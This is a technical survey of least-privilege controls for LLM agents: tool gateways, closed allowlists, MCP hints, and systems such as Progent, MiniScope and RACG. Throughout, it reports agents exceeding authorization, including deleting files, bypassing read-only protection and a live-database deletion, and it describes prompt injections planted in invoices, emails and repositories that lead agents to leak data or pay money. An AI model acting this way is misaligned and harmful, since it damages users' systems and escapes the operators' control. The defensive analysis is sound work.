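*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one part of the test, each model received a request, a document describing what it was allowed to do, and the full list of tools for email, online shopping or files. It then named the tools it would use. Depending on the model, between 43.8% and 61.2% of answers included a tool outside the smallest sufficient set. This is a strict measure, because an unnecessary tool counts even if it is no more powerful than the necessary ones. The results also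 depended heavily on how attractive the broader tools were. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 4.5% of requests when the right choice was straightforward, but on 97.8% when a broader tool needed fewer arguments.

Written limits worked better in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested real programming agents. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing an old file with the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the file. Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorized in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't spell out the limits, and in none of the paired runs when it did.

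But users rarely list everything an agent mustn't touch. The harness, meaning the product around the model, also made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every harness, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. It was lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This suggests that a company can gain more from changing the harness than from changing the model.

An explicit ban doesn't work on every recent model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real programming sessions with another language model playing the user and inventing the tool results. The agent needed to edit a read-only file. When nothing forbade it, GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the protection most often. When the project's instructions explicitly banned this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 continued to bypass the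 protection.

### When an attacker supplies the reason

In all these tests the user's request was harmless. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents use their privileges during a prompt injection attack. Its test system, GrantBox, runs 10 real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud computers, databases, email and files. These tools actually run, which partly answers the objection that ToolPrivBench only simulates its tools.

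The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, such as orders to leak or destroy data. They gave each malicious request a plausible reason and inserted it into material the agent would read. For each model and way of working, they ran 500 pairs of ordinary and malicious requests.

Across four models, the attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time. The rate was 90.6% when the agents chose each call after seeing the previous result, and 79.1% when they wrote a complete plan first. Planning first lowered GPT-5's rate from 90.2% to 71.2% but slightly raised DeepSeek-v3's. Models were more likely to ask for confirmation before destructive actions than before minor tampering, such as marking unfinished tasks as done.

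Zhang and colleagues tested no defences, so their results don't show how much a least-privilege instruction would have helped. There is reason to doubt it would have been enough, because such an instruction allows a powerful tool when the task requires one, and a planted line in an invoice can make `run_query` look as necessary as `schedule_payment`.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

In one of the best results, GPT-5.2 with both labels and the instruction still used a high-privilege tool in 2.4% of scenarios, or about 13 of 544. That rate is too high for a tool that can erase the ledger, particularly since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, though it may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a disorganized calendar. Leaving `run_query` out of the tool set removes the remaining chance that the agent will use it.

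A model's preference is also hard to verify. Llama-3.1-8B over-reached in 55.9% of scenarios in the original ToolPrivBench results, but in only 12.9% when Parkinson and colleagues ran the same scenarios with a different setup. A company that relied on an instruction would have to retest it whenever the company changed the model or setup. A company that used an allowlist would have to review it when its tools or tasks changed, but not because a new model responded differently to the same instruction.

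Instructions and labels remain useful for choices the harness leaves open. A programming agent may need both a narrow file editor and a shell, and should preferably use the editor when either would do. But an administrator who knows that three tools are enough for the accounts agent has little reason to add `run_query` and then ask the agent not to use it.

Closing the tool set doesn't make the agent persist after an error, and an agent without a more powerful tool might stop, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did. None of these experiments measured how many tasks agents would finish with only the standard tools. If an error is known to be temporary, the harness can repeat the call before the model sees the error. This is safe for `lookup_supplier`, which only reads data. Before repeating a `post_entry` call, the harness must check that the first one didn't go through, or it could enter the same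 invoice twice.

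## Tool sets closed by default: how a call is allowed or refused

If the limit on an agent's tools belongs outside the model, ordinary software has to enforce it. A tool gateway is software that receives every tool call the model outputs and either runs or refuses it. It can be part of the harness or a separate service between the harness and the tool servers. To keep a tool set closed, the gateway refuses every call that no rule explicitly allows.

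### Visible, runnable and credentialed tools

The accounts agent's access to `schedule_payment` depends on three separate settings. The tool is visible if its definition is in the model's context. It is runnable if the gateway will run a call to it. It is credentialed if the payment system accepts requests made with its password or access token. Someone who changes one of these settings can easily assume, wrongly, that the other two have changed with it.

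Suppose the harness leaves the definition of `schedule_payment` out of the context, but the gateway still runs any call whose name matches a tool it has on record. The model is then less likely to call the tool. But a planted line in an invoice can supply the name and arguments, and if the model copies them into a call, the payment goes out. The model could also guess the name, since it isn't unusual.

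The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) uses separate requests for listing and calling tools. A client sends `tools/list` to discover the tools and `tools/call` to run one. Removing a tool from the `tools/list` response does not block calls to it unless the server or gateway also checks `tools/call` requests.

When a harness loads tool descriptions only on demand, the agent can still reach every tool in the catalogue by searching for it, as with Alibaba Cloud's shortlist. The Model Context Protocol is built for this kind of use. Its tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them automatically.

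Credentials can cause the opposite mistake. An administrator may remove `schedule_payment` from the gateway's list but leave the payment system's password in a file on the same machine. An agent with a shell could read the file and contact the payment system directly. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a valid token proves that a request comes from a known system, but not that it belongs to the current task.

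For the invoice task, the company should change all three settings, although only the gateway's refusal closes the tool set. Hiding the definition saves tokens and keeps the agent from trying calls that will fail. Withholding the credential protects the company if the gateway has a fault or the agent bypasses it.

### One call, step by step

When the accounts agent has a closed tool set, a call goes through six steps.

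1. **Registration.** Before the agent runs, an administrator records each tool's server, name and version, together with a hash of its definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the definition. The server has to be part of the record because the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) asks only that names be unique within a server, so two servers can both offer `post_entry`.
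2. **Exposure.** When a clerk starts the task, the harness puts the definitions of the permitted tools in the context and leaves out the rest.
3. **Rule lookup.** The model outputs a call. The gateway looks for that tool in the policy for this task and refuses the call if it finds no rule.
4. **Argument check.** The gateway checks the type of each argument, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the limits in the rule. The conversion is necessary because the path `/invoices/inbox/../../payroll/salaries.pdf` begins with a permitted folder but leads to a different one. Each pair of dots means "go up one folder".
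5. **Execution.** The gateway runs the tool with credentials that it holds itself, so the password never enters the model's context. It returns the result to the harness.
6. **Log entry.** The gateway records the task, the tool, the arguments with any sensitive fields blacked out, its decision and the rule behind the decision. It also logs refusals, which may indicate an attack or a missing entry in the list. Surapani and colleagues recommend a log that the agent can't alter, for instance one in which every entry contains a hash of the entry before it.

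A policy for entering invoices can be quite short:

```
task: enter_invoices
if_no_rule_matches: refuse
if_argument_is_unknown: refuse

allow:
  accounting/read_invoice:
    file: inside /invoices/inbox/
  accounting/lookup_supplier:
    name: text of up to 100 characters
  accounting/post_entry:
    amount: from 0.01 to 10000
    currency: EUR
    account: from 5000 to 5999
```

The table shows what the gateway does with three calls under this policy.

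| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `post_entry(amount=1840, currency="EUR", account=5200)` | Allow | The tool has a rule, and all three arguments are within its limits |
| `schedule_payment(supplier="Harlow Paper", amount=1840)` | Refuse | The policy has no rule for this tool |
| `read_invoice(file="/invoices/inbox/../../payroll/salaries.pdf")` | Refuse | The file is outside the permitted folder |

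The gateway refuses the payment without having to work out why the model made the second call. The cause could be a planted instruction, a misunderstanding or a sensible guess about what the clerk would want next.

Argument limits are better at catching implausible values than wrong ones. The gateway will allow the entry if the agent misreads 1,840 as 1,480, but it will falsely deny a genuine invoice for 12,000. A stricter rule could require the amount to match the total that `read_invoice` returned for the same file. That would catch the misreading, but not a total the supplier had inflated.

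### When no rule matches or the policy service is down

The principle of fail-safe defaults requires the gateway to refuse a call that matches no rule. The gateway must also fail closed, which means refusing calls when it can't get a decision, for instance because the service that stores the policies has crashed. If it ran calls without a decision, an attacker could remove every restriction by overloading that service.

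The Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checking tool calls described in Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call* (2026), requires failing closed. Operators can choose to let calls through during an outage while they develop or migrate a system, but the log must record that choice. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a feature of its software development platform, describes a broader refusal, in which the agent gets no tools at all if the service that applies the rules has a persistent error.

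Failing closed means an outage of the policy service stops the invoice run, even though the accounting system still works. A company that can't accept this needs a second policy server or a local copy of the rules.

The gateway should also give a reason when it refuses a call. In the Open Agent Passport, a refusal includes a code and a readable explanation, for example that the recipient isn't on the allowed list. The agent can pass the explanation to the clerk, who can ask an administrator to correct the policy if the refusal was a mistake. GitLab notes that an agent may try another approach after a user rejects a call, so the gateway has to apply the same policy to whatever the agent tries next.

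### Narrowing more than the list of tools

The sample policy restricts the accounts agent at two (inventory and argument) of the five levels that Surapani and colleagues propose. Each of the other three (invocation, data and delegation) would restrict the agent further.

At the invocation level, a rule could allow `post_entry` only after `read_invoice` and `lookup_supplier` have succeeded for the same invoice, or limit how many times the agent can call it. At the data level, the gateway could delete the bank details from the result of `lookup_supplier` before the model receives it, because the agent needs only the supplier's name and number to make an entry. At the delegation level, if the accounts agent sends a Polish invoice to a translation agent, the translation agent should receive the text but not the right to post entries.

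Each extra level makes the policy longer and harder to maintain, particularly if somebody has to write a new policy for every task. For entering invoices, the data limit is probably most worth the effort, because it takes only one rule and keeps bank details away from an agent that doesn't need them.

The gateway's position determines which facts it can use. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to send the user's salary to an outside address. The assistant reads the calendar, as the user authorized, and then outputs a call to look up the salary and another to email it. A well-placed check refuses both calls without needing to recognize the invitation as an attack, because the user granted access only to the calendar and the arguments come from untrusted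 text.

A check next to the model can block the email, but it misses any call that a second agent makes by another route. A check built around the email tool can forbid outside recipients, but it can't tell that the user didn't request this email. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it has to refuse all outside mail or let this message through. The software that coordinates the job has the history needed to make the right decision, but only the service can stop a call that has bypassed that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

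The accounts agent's case is much easier with a closed tool set, because the set contains no tool for sending email. The gateway's position matters more for tasks that include sending messages.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport gives each agent a signed file that lists its capabilities and limits. For example, an accounts agent's passport could permit it to read files and make payments of up to $100. Separate policies set the rules for each type of action, such as refunds or file exports. Before every tool call, the harness must wait for a decision from the authorization software.

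That software performs its checks in a fixed order. It refuses the call if the passport isn't active, if the passport doesn't list the capability, if no policy exists for the capability, or if nobody has verified the agent's owner thoroughly enough. It then compares the call's arguments with each rule and refuses the call if they violate any of them. A call that passes all the checks runs, unless the passport requires human approval. Uchibeke's own implementation didn't yet include the approval step in March 2026.

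Fixed rules decide each call without using a language model. They can only compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list, so the checks are short and the same call, passport and policy always produce the same result. In tests of 1,000 requests for each configuration, the online service took a median of 53 to 54 milliseconds to decide, and 99% of decisions took 77 milliseconds or less. These times exclude network travel to the service. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate Python process. Uchibeke estimates that tools usually take between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run, so the delay is noticeable but acceptable.

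Uchibeke also reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The agent used the same model throughout, but the policy differed between tiers.

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attacks | 588 | 0 |
| Success rate | 74.6% | 0% |

Under the permissive policy, the model itself declined to output a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Nearly all the others succeeded. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for defeating the restrictive policy.

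The zero is less informative than it looks. Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy in one place as granting no capabilities and having a $0 limit, and in another as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set amounts. If the first description is correct, no transfer was possible whatever the participants wrote, and the contest tested only whether anyone could get a call past the check. It is still useful to know that 879 attempts failed to do so. The contest had no ordinary customers, so it can't be used to estimate how many legitimate transfers a useful policy would refuse. Participants also chose their own tiers, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software and ran the contest.

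He acknowledges two further weaknesses in the design. It depends on the harness requesting a decision before every call, so an attacker who controls the harness can skip the check. It also judges each call separately, which would let an agent move a large sum in several small payments.

### What current products do by default

GitLab's tool rules, still in beta, apply to agents that work on software projects. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* covers Azure SRE Agent, which monitors and repairs cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how to block MCP tools that change data. Anthropic's documentation describes the permission rules in Claude Code. None of the four systems has a fully closed tool set by default.

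| Product | How it applies rules | What happens when no specific rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A project's rule comes first, then the group's rule, then a default for the type of tool | By the default table, reading tools run, and writing and deleting tools need the user's approval |
| Azure SRE Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | The call runs, unless the tool requires approval and the agent is in Review mode |
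| Google Cloud, with the sample deny policy | Refuses any tool not marked read-only | The policy doesn't block tools marked read-only |
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | The permission mode determines the result |

GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about whether a tool needs approval by default. According to its table of defaults, writing and deleting tools do, but according to a later sentence, a tool with no rule at any level is always allowed. The later sentence may apply only to tools that GitLab hasn't classified. Until GitLab clarifies this, an administrator should set a rule for every tool that can change something. Setting a tool to "Always Deny" both blocks it and hides it from the agent.

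Azure SRE Agent is the most open of the four. A company that sets no rules gets the agent's ordinary behaviour, and in Autonomous mode even calls that would otherwise wait for approval go ahead. An administrator can't close the tool set by denying `*`, the pattern that matches all tools, and then allowing three of them, because the system checks deny rules first and would block those three as well. An administrator could instead write a hook, a script that runs before each call, to refuse everything outside a list. The hook needs care because Microsoft lets a hook's permission override every other rule, including a global denial.

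Azure SRE Agent's rules can limit arguments only for tools that run commands, by matching patterns in the command's text. One of Microsoft's examples blocks any Azure command containing "delete". That pattern doesn't cover Python scripts, so an administrator has to write a separate rule for them. This problem is common with lists of forbidden actions, because an agent can often perform the same action in several ways.

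Google Cloud's sample policy, once a company attaches it, blocks calls to tools that can write data. It treats a tool with no label as one that can write, so a call to that tool returns an error. It does not block tools that only read data, which would be too permissive for an agent that could read the payroll. Deny policies can also use a tool's name as a condition, so a company could probably write one that refuses every tool not on a list.

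In Claude Code, a call that matches no rule may prompt the user or run immediately, depending on the permission mode. Anthropic describes Manual mode as reviewing every action. At the other extreme, in `bypassPermissions` mode, deny rules still block calls but allow rules have no effect, presumably because most calls no longer need permission. A hook in Claude Code can't override a deny rule, which is safer than Azure SRE Agent's arrangement. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's software kit can supply a function that decides every call the rules leave open, and they can close the tool set by making that function refuse every call it receives.

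Asking a person is a reasonable default for a programming assistant with its user at the keyboard. It is much less suitable for an agent that enters invoices overnight, because the call would either wait until morning or run without review.

Many projects may not have set any limits. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the files that automate builds and tests in GitHub. Madatha calls the result only indicative because the detection software was unreliable and found just 31 true cases. The study may also have missed limits that users keep elsewhere, such as in Claude Code's settings file.

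### When a server adds or changes a tool

An allowlist blocks a newly added tool such as `delete_supplier`, as long as each entry names one tool. If the administrator allowed `accounting/*` to save time, the new tool is available as soon as the server offers it.

A change to an existing tool is harder to catch. Suppose the operator of the accounting server adds an optional argument, `pay_now`, to `post_entry`. The tool's name stays the same, so a rule based only on the name will let the agent post an entry and pay the supplier in a single call. Under the sample policy, the gateway refuses unknown arguments, and it can suspend the tool until somebody has reviewed it because the hash from the registration step no longer matches. Surapani and colleagues also recommend a new approval whenever a tool or its definition changes.

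MCP helps administrators notice such changes, but not reliably. Under the June 2025 revision, support for change notices is optional, and a server that has announced support is advised but not required to send one when its list changes. The 2026 revision also lets a client keep a copy of the list for a period the server sets, so the client's list can be out of date (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the same revision stops a server's tool list from varying between connections. If a company wants its invoice connection to have a shorter list than its payment connection, the harness or the gateway therefore has to shorten it.

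A change to a tool is hardest to detect when the tool's definition stays the same. If the operator rewrites `post_entry` so that it also emails a copy of each entry to a third party, the name, arguments and hash do not change. Surapani and colleagues call this implementation drift. A company can prevent it by running its own copy of the server, fixed at one version. If an outside firm runs the server, the company has to rely on the contract and limit the data it sends.

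### How far to trust MCP's read-only hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints, which could save administrators from classifying hundreds of tools by hand. A March 2026 post from the project explains what the hints mean and gives their defaults (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What it indicates | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
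| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

By default, a client should treat a tool without hints as one that can make destructive changes. Many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

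The hints are only as reliable as the server that supplies them. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files when the agent calls it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust, and another reviewer wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. The specification requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

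The hints are useful when the company runs the accounting server itself. For instance, the gateway could use `idempotentHint` to decide which failed calls it can repeat. If the server comes from the internet, a hint that makes a rule stricter is worth following, since a false one causes only inconvenience, but a hint that relaxes a rule needs independent confirmation, such as from someone who has read the tool's code.

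Even a tool that really is read-only, such as one that reads the payroll, can contribute to a leak. The MCP project therefore recommends network controls or sandboxes to guarantee that data can't leave.

### Two incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, had deleted his project's live database. He had told the agent to make no further changes. That instruction was text in the agent's context, so it could influence the model but couldn't block a tool call.

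A closed list of tool names might not have helped either. A programming agent often has to create and delete database tables while it builds an application, and it uses the same tool for a test database and a live one. The calls differ only in their arguments, so the gateway would need a rule that limits changes to the test database. If the agent works through a shell, even that rule may be hard to enforce, because a script can contain the connection to the live database. The safest remedy is to withhold the live database's password. After the incident, Replit announced a related change, separating development databases from live ones.

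In the second case, an agent acted on someone else's system. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym permitted. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cited the incident as an example of an agent doing what the user asked in a way the user hadn't approved.

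ASD's account doesn't identify the tools involved, but an agent that books classes must have some way to change bookings. If it used an ordinary booking tool, it misused a tool it needed. An allowlist of tool names could not have prevented that, but limits on the tool's arguments might have. A gateway on the user's side could have refused dates outside the booking period and changes to anyone else's booking, if someone had written the gym's rules into the policy. If the agent worked through a web browser, the gateway could have checked only clicks and page requests, which are much harder to match with such rules.

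ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they affect other users. Requiring approval before any cancellation would have been sensible here, because the agent couldn't reverse one. But the gym's booking system was best positioned to refuse both changes, because it holds the booking rules and the record of each customer's place. A check there would also apply to every agent and person who uses the system.

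## Narrowing the tool set for each task or step

An administrator can write policies by hand, like the one for entering invoices, if the agent has only a few tasks. But the accounts agent also pays approved invoices, and next month the department may want it to reconcile bank statements. A single list covering all these tasks must include `schedule_payment`, which would then be available even while the agent is entering invoices. A separate list for each task avoids this, but somebody has to write each one.

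According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from programming. A common type of GitHub access token lets a coding agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (code project) its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a bug, which requires write access.

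Users can seldom write the policy for their own requests. A clerk who wants invoices entered doesn't know which tools that requires or what their arguments mean. Specialists often grant too much access as well. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that developers configure, had more privileges than they needed. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and identified 6,590 with actions that went beyond the user's task.

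If an agent asks the user to approve each call, nobody has to write a policy, but one vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Even if most of those requests were legitimate, as they may well have been, someone who approves almost everything is likely to approve the occasional bad request too. Several research groups have therefore tried to work out automatically which tools a task needs.

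### Progent: a policy written by a model

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for tool calls and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the tool set is closed by default.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool definitions. For "enter today's invoices", it might produce three rules much like the administrator's. But some requests don't reveal at the start what they will require. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy can allow only a search for that email, because nobody yet knows what it contains. Progent therefore reconsiders the policy after each tool call:

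1. A model receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the call, but not the call's result. It decides whether the policy might need to change.
2. If it might, the model receives the result as well and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver compares the new policy with the old one. This is a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse.
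4. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. If one does, the change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent adopts a new policy P′ without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. Between two approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink or stay the same, but never grow. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

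In the example, Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails as a Slack message. The agent needs three more tools, so the policy has to grow, and someone has to approve the change. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack name, the policy narrows automatically and allows messages to that name only. The agent then reads the recent emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model that updates the policy is fooled into adding `send_email`, the solver detects that the policy has grown, and the approver can refuse the change.

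The solver can't distinguish Alice's legitimate request from the attacker's instruction, because both arrive as text in a tool result and expand the policy. It only ensures that neither takes effect without approval.

### What Progent achieved on AgentDojo

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It covers banking, Slack messages, travel bookings, and office work with email, calendars and files. In each test, a user gives the agent an ordinary task. In the versions with an attack, a tool returns data containing a planted instruction to carry out a second, harmful task. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds. Both rates matter because an agent that refused to call any tool would resist every attack.

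The table shows Progent's results with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---:|---|
| No defence | 39.9% | Baseline |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% | About the same |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% | About the same, and more than with the first policy only |

The last row describes a user who approves everything, which Shi and colleagues chose as the worst case. The solver provides no protection there, since nobody refuses an expansion. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies for these tasks, not a test of monotonic confinement. Fewer attacks succeeded when the system automatically refused every expansion. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would never approve unrestricted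 payments or an attacker's address.

Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so human review is much more practical than prompting the user for every call. However, a user who has learned to approve everything could still approve an attack.

Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model lists the tools the task needs, and the harness removes the others. The agent completed fewer tasks with this filter than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded, because the filter can't restrict the arguments of a tool call. On payment day, it would have to either block all payments by the accounts agent or allow payments to anyone, whereas a Progent rule could specify the supplier and the amount.

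There are reasons to expect somewhat worse results in practice. The evaluation used a general rule that always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, so the task-specific policies mainly limited other tools. It also excluded two attacks that trick the agent into booking a different but legitimate hotel, which a policy can't prevent because the task needs the booking tool. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little effect on task completion. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task required.

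The benefit is also smaller for models that are better at resisting planted instructions. With no defence, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, which is no longer a recent model, succeeded 6.8% of the time, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, object to having a model write the policy, because telling it to respect least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will. They start instead from permissions that online services have already defined. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, allows a group of operations, such as reading a calendar.

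MiniScope arranges these scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope permits more tools than another, it counts as broader and more sensitive. The system then works as follows:

1. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in the plan. It treats this as an integer program, a type of optimization problem in which, for example, each scope is either in the set or out of it.
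3. If the user hasn't already granted some of these permissions, MiniScope prompts for them.
4. It checks each call against the granted permissions and uses the account credentials itself, so the agent never has them.

For the invoice task, suppose the accounting service offers one scope for reading invoices, one for posting entries and one for full access. MiniScope would request the first two, because together they cover the plan and allow less than full access.

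As with tool sets, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues use a cost model to choose between the remaining options and don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. The choice depends on the judgement of whoever assigned the costs, although it looks mathematical. ToolPrivBench avoids this difficulty by excluding scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

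Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with requests that a language model had generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared it with a system in which a language model chose the permissions. In that system, commercial models scored 70% to 83% for how close they came to the optimal choice, and open models scored 20% to 34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by at most 7%. The researchers also used it to check existing connectors between AI assistants and online services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed.

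The evaluation measured the size of the permission sets, the delay and the effort for users. It didn't measure how often attacks succeeded, so it can't be compared directly with Progent. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, users could easily get used to the prompts and stop reading them.

MiniScope trusts the user's decisions and assumes that each tool behaves as specified, but it doesn't trust the model or the data that tools return. This leaves two gaps. First, the agent writes the plan, so if a planted instruction leads it to include a payment, MiniScope will calculate the smallest set of permissions that allows the payment, and only the user can stop it. Second, once the user has granted a scope, a misled agent can make any call the scope covers. For example, if the user grants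 permission to send email for one legitimate message, the agent could also email a stranger. Zhu and colleagues accept this in exchange for fewer permission prompts.

### Showing the agent only the tools for the next step

A tool set for a whole task can still include tools the agent doesn't need at a given moment. Before paying an invoice, the accounts agent has to check that a manager has approved it. The agent doesn't need `schedule_payment` during that check.

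AgenTRIM, a system that Betser and colleagues published in 2026, filters an agent's tools at each step. Surapani and colleagues describe it as working in two stages. Before the agent runs, AgenTRIM reconstructs and verifies each tool's interface, so later decisions don't rest solely on what the tool's developer wrote. While the agent runs, AgenTRIM adjusts the available tools to the current step and considers the task's status when it validates calls. Betser and colleagues tested the system on attacks from AgentDojo.

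With this approach, it is hard to know which tools the next step needs. Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), also from 2026, describes each tool with a contract that lists the facts that must be true before the tool can run and the facts that become true afterwards. For instance, `post_entry` might need the invoice total and the supplier's number, and the entry would exist after it runs. CMTF searches for a short sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal, then shows the agent only the tools it needs for the next step.

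CMTF has no concept of danger. If the shortest route to the goal starts with a tool that deletes a file, it shows that tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, by the same two researchers, addresses this with Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). Every contract gets a risk level, and tools above the lowest level also get one or more authorization facts. For `schedule_payment`, the risk would be high and the authorization fact could be `payment_approved`. At each step, RACG does the following:

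1. If the agent has reached the goal, it shows no tools.
2. Otherwise it searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score, which combines length and risk.
3. It takes the tools that could run next in that sequence and removes any whose authorization facts are missing.
4. If no tools remain, it shows the least risky tool that can establish a missing fact, for instance one that requests a manager's approval.
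5. If no trusted tool can do so, it shows nothing risky and asks for a person to intervene.

The score of a sequence is

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ, which determines how long a detour is worth taking to avoid risk. With λ = 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the search prefers any low-risk sequence of up to eight steps. With λ = 0.5, the same high-risk step scores only 3, and a safe route with four steps loses.

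### Attack success and task success in RACG's tests

The researchers built their own benchmark, RiskGate, with 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looks useful before anyone has authorized it. They replaced the language model with a simple program that obeys a planted instruction whenever the necessary tool is visible. The table shows the results for different ways of choosing the visible tools. The last column gives an estimate of how much text is needed to describe those tools.

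| Tools shown | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% | 29,875 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% | 3,414 |
| Every tool that could run now | 75% | 100% | 2,464 |
| CMTF | 25% | 100% | 1,252 |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% | 1,241 |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% | 1,350 |

Choosing tools by relevance greatly reduced the amount of text but didn't stop any attacks, because a tool for sending email is highly relevant to a task about email. In the row for λ = 0.5, the filter was badly tuned, so the search kept choosing a dangerous shortcut that the authorization check then blocked, and tasks failed even though a safe route existed.

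With λ = 2, RACG appears to avoid the trade-off between security and completed tasks, but the researchers wrote the tasks, contracts and attacks themselves. CMTF's 25% reflects only that 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. The researchers say the most important gap is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

They repeated the comparison of CMTF and RACG with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of the attacks under CMTF and in none under RACG. The results were this uniform partly because the test made the models select a tool wherever the interface allowed this, and the filter left them few tools to choose from. RACG used about 17% more tokens than CMTF because of the extra authorization steps.

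The protection depends on where the authorization facts come from. When the researchers let planted text set those facts, the success rate of attacks rose from 0% to 25%, the same as under CMTF. Text in an invoice such as "approved by the manager" must never be able to set `payment_approved`. This requirement can be subtle. In RiskGate, the tool that reads an email can also confirm the recipient of a reply, but only if it uses verified information about the message and ignores the message's text. Programmers could easily get this wrong in a real tool.

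RACG reduces the writing, since a company with 40 tools needs 40 contracts no matter how many tasks it has. But it needs the goal in the form of facts, which RiskGate supplies with every task. In real use, something has to translate the clerk's request into a goal. If a model does that and includes a payment by mistake, the payment tools become part of the route, and the authorization check is the only protection left.

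### When the policy comes out too wide

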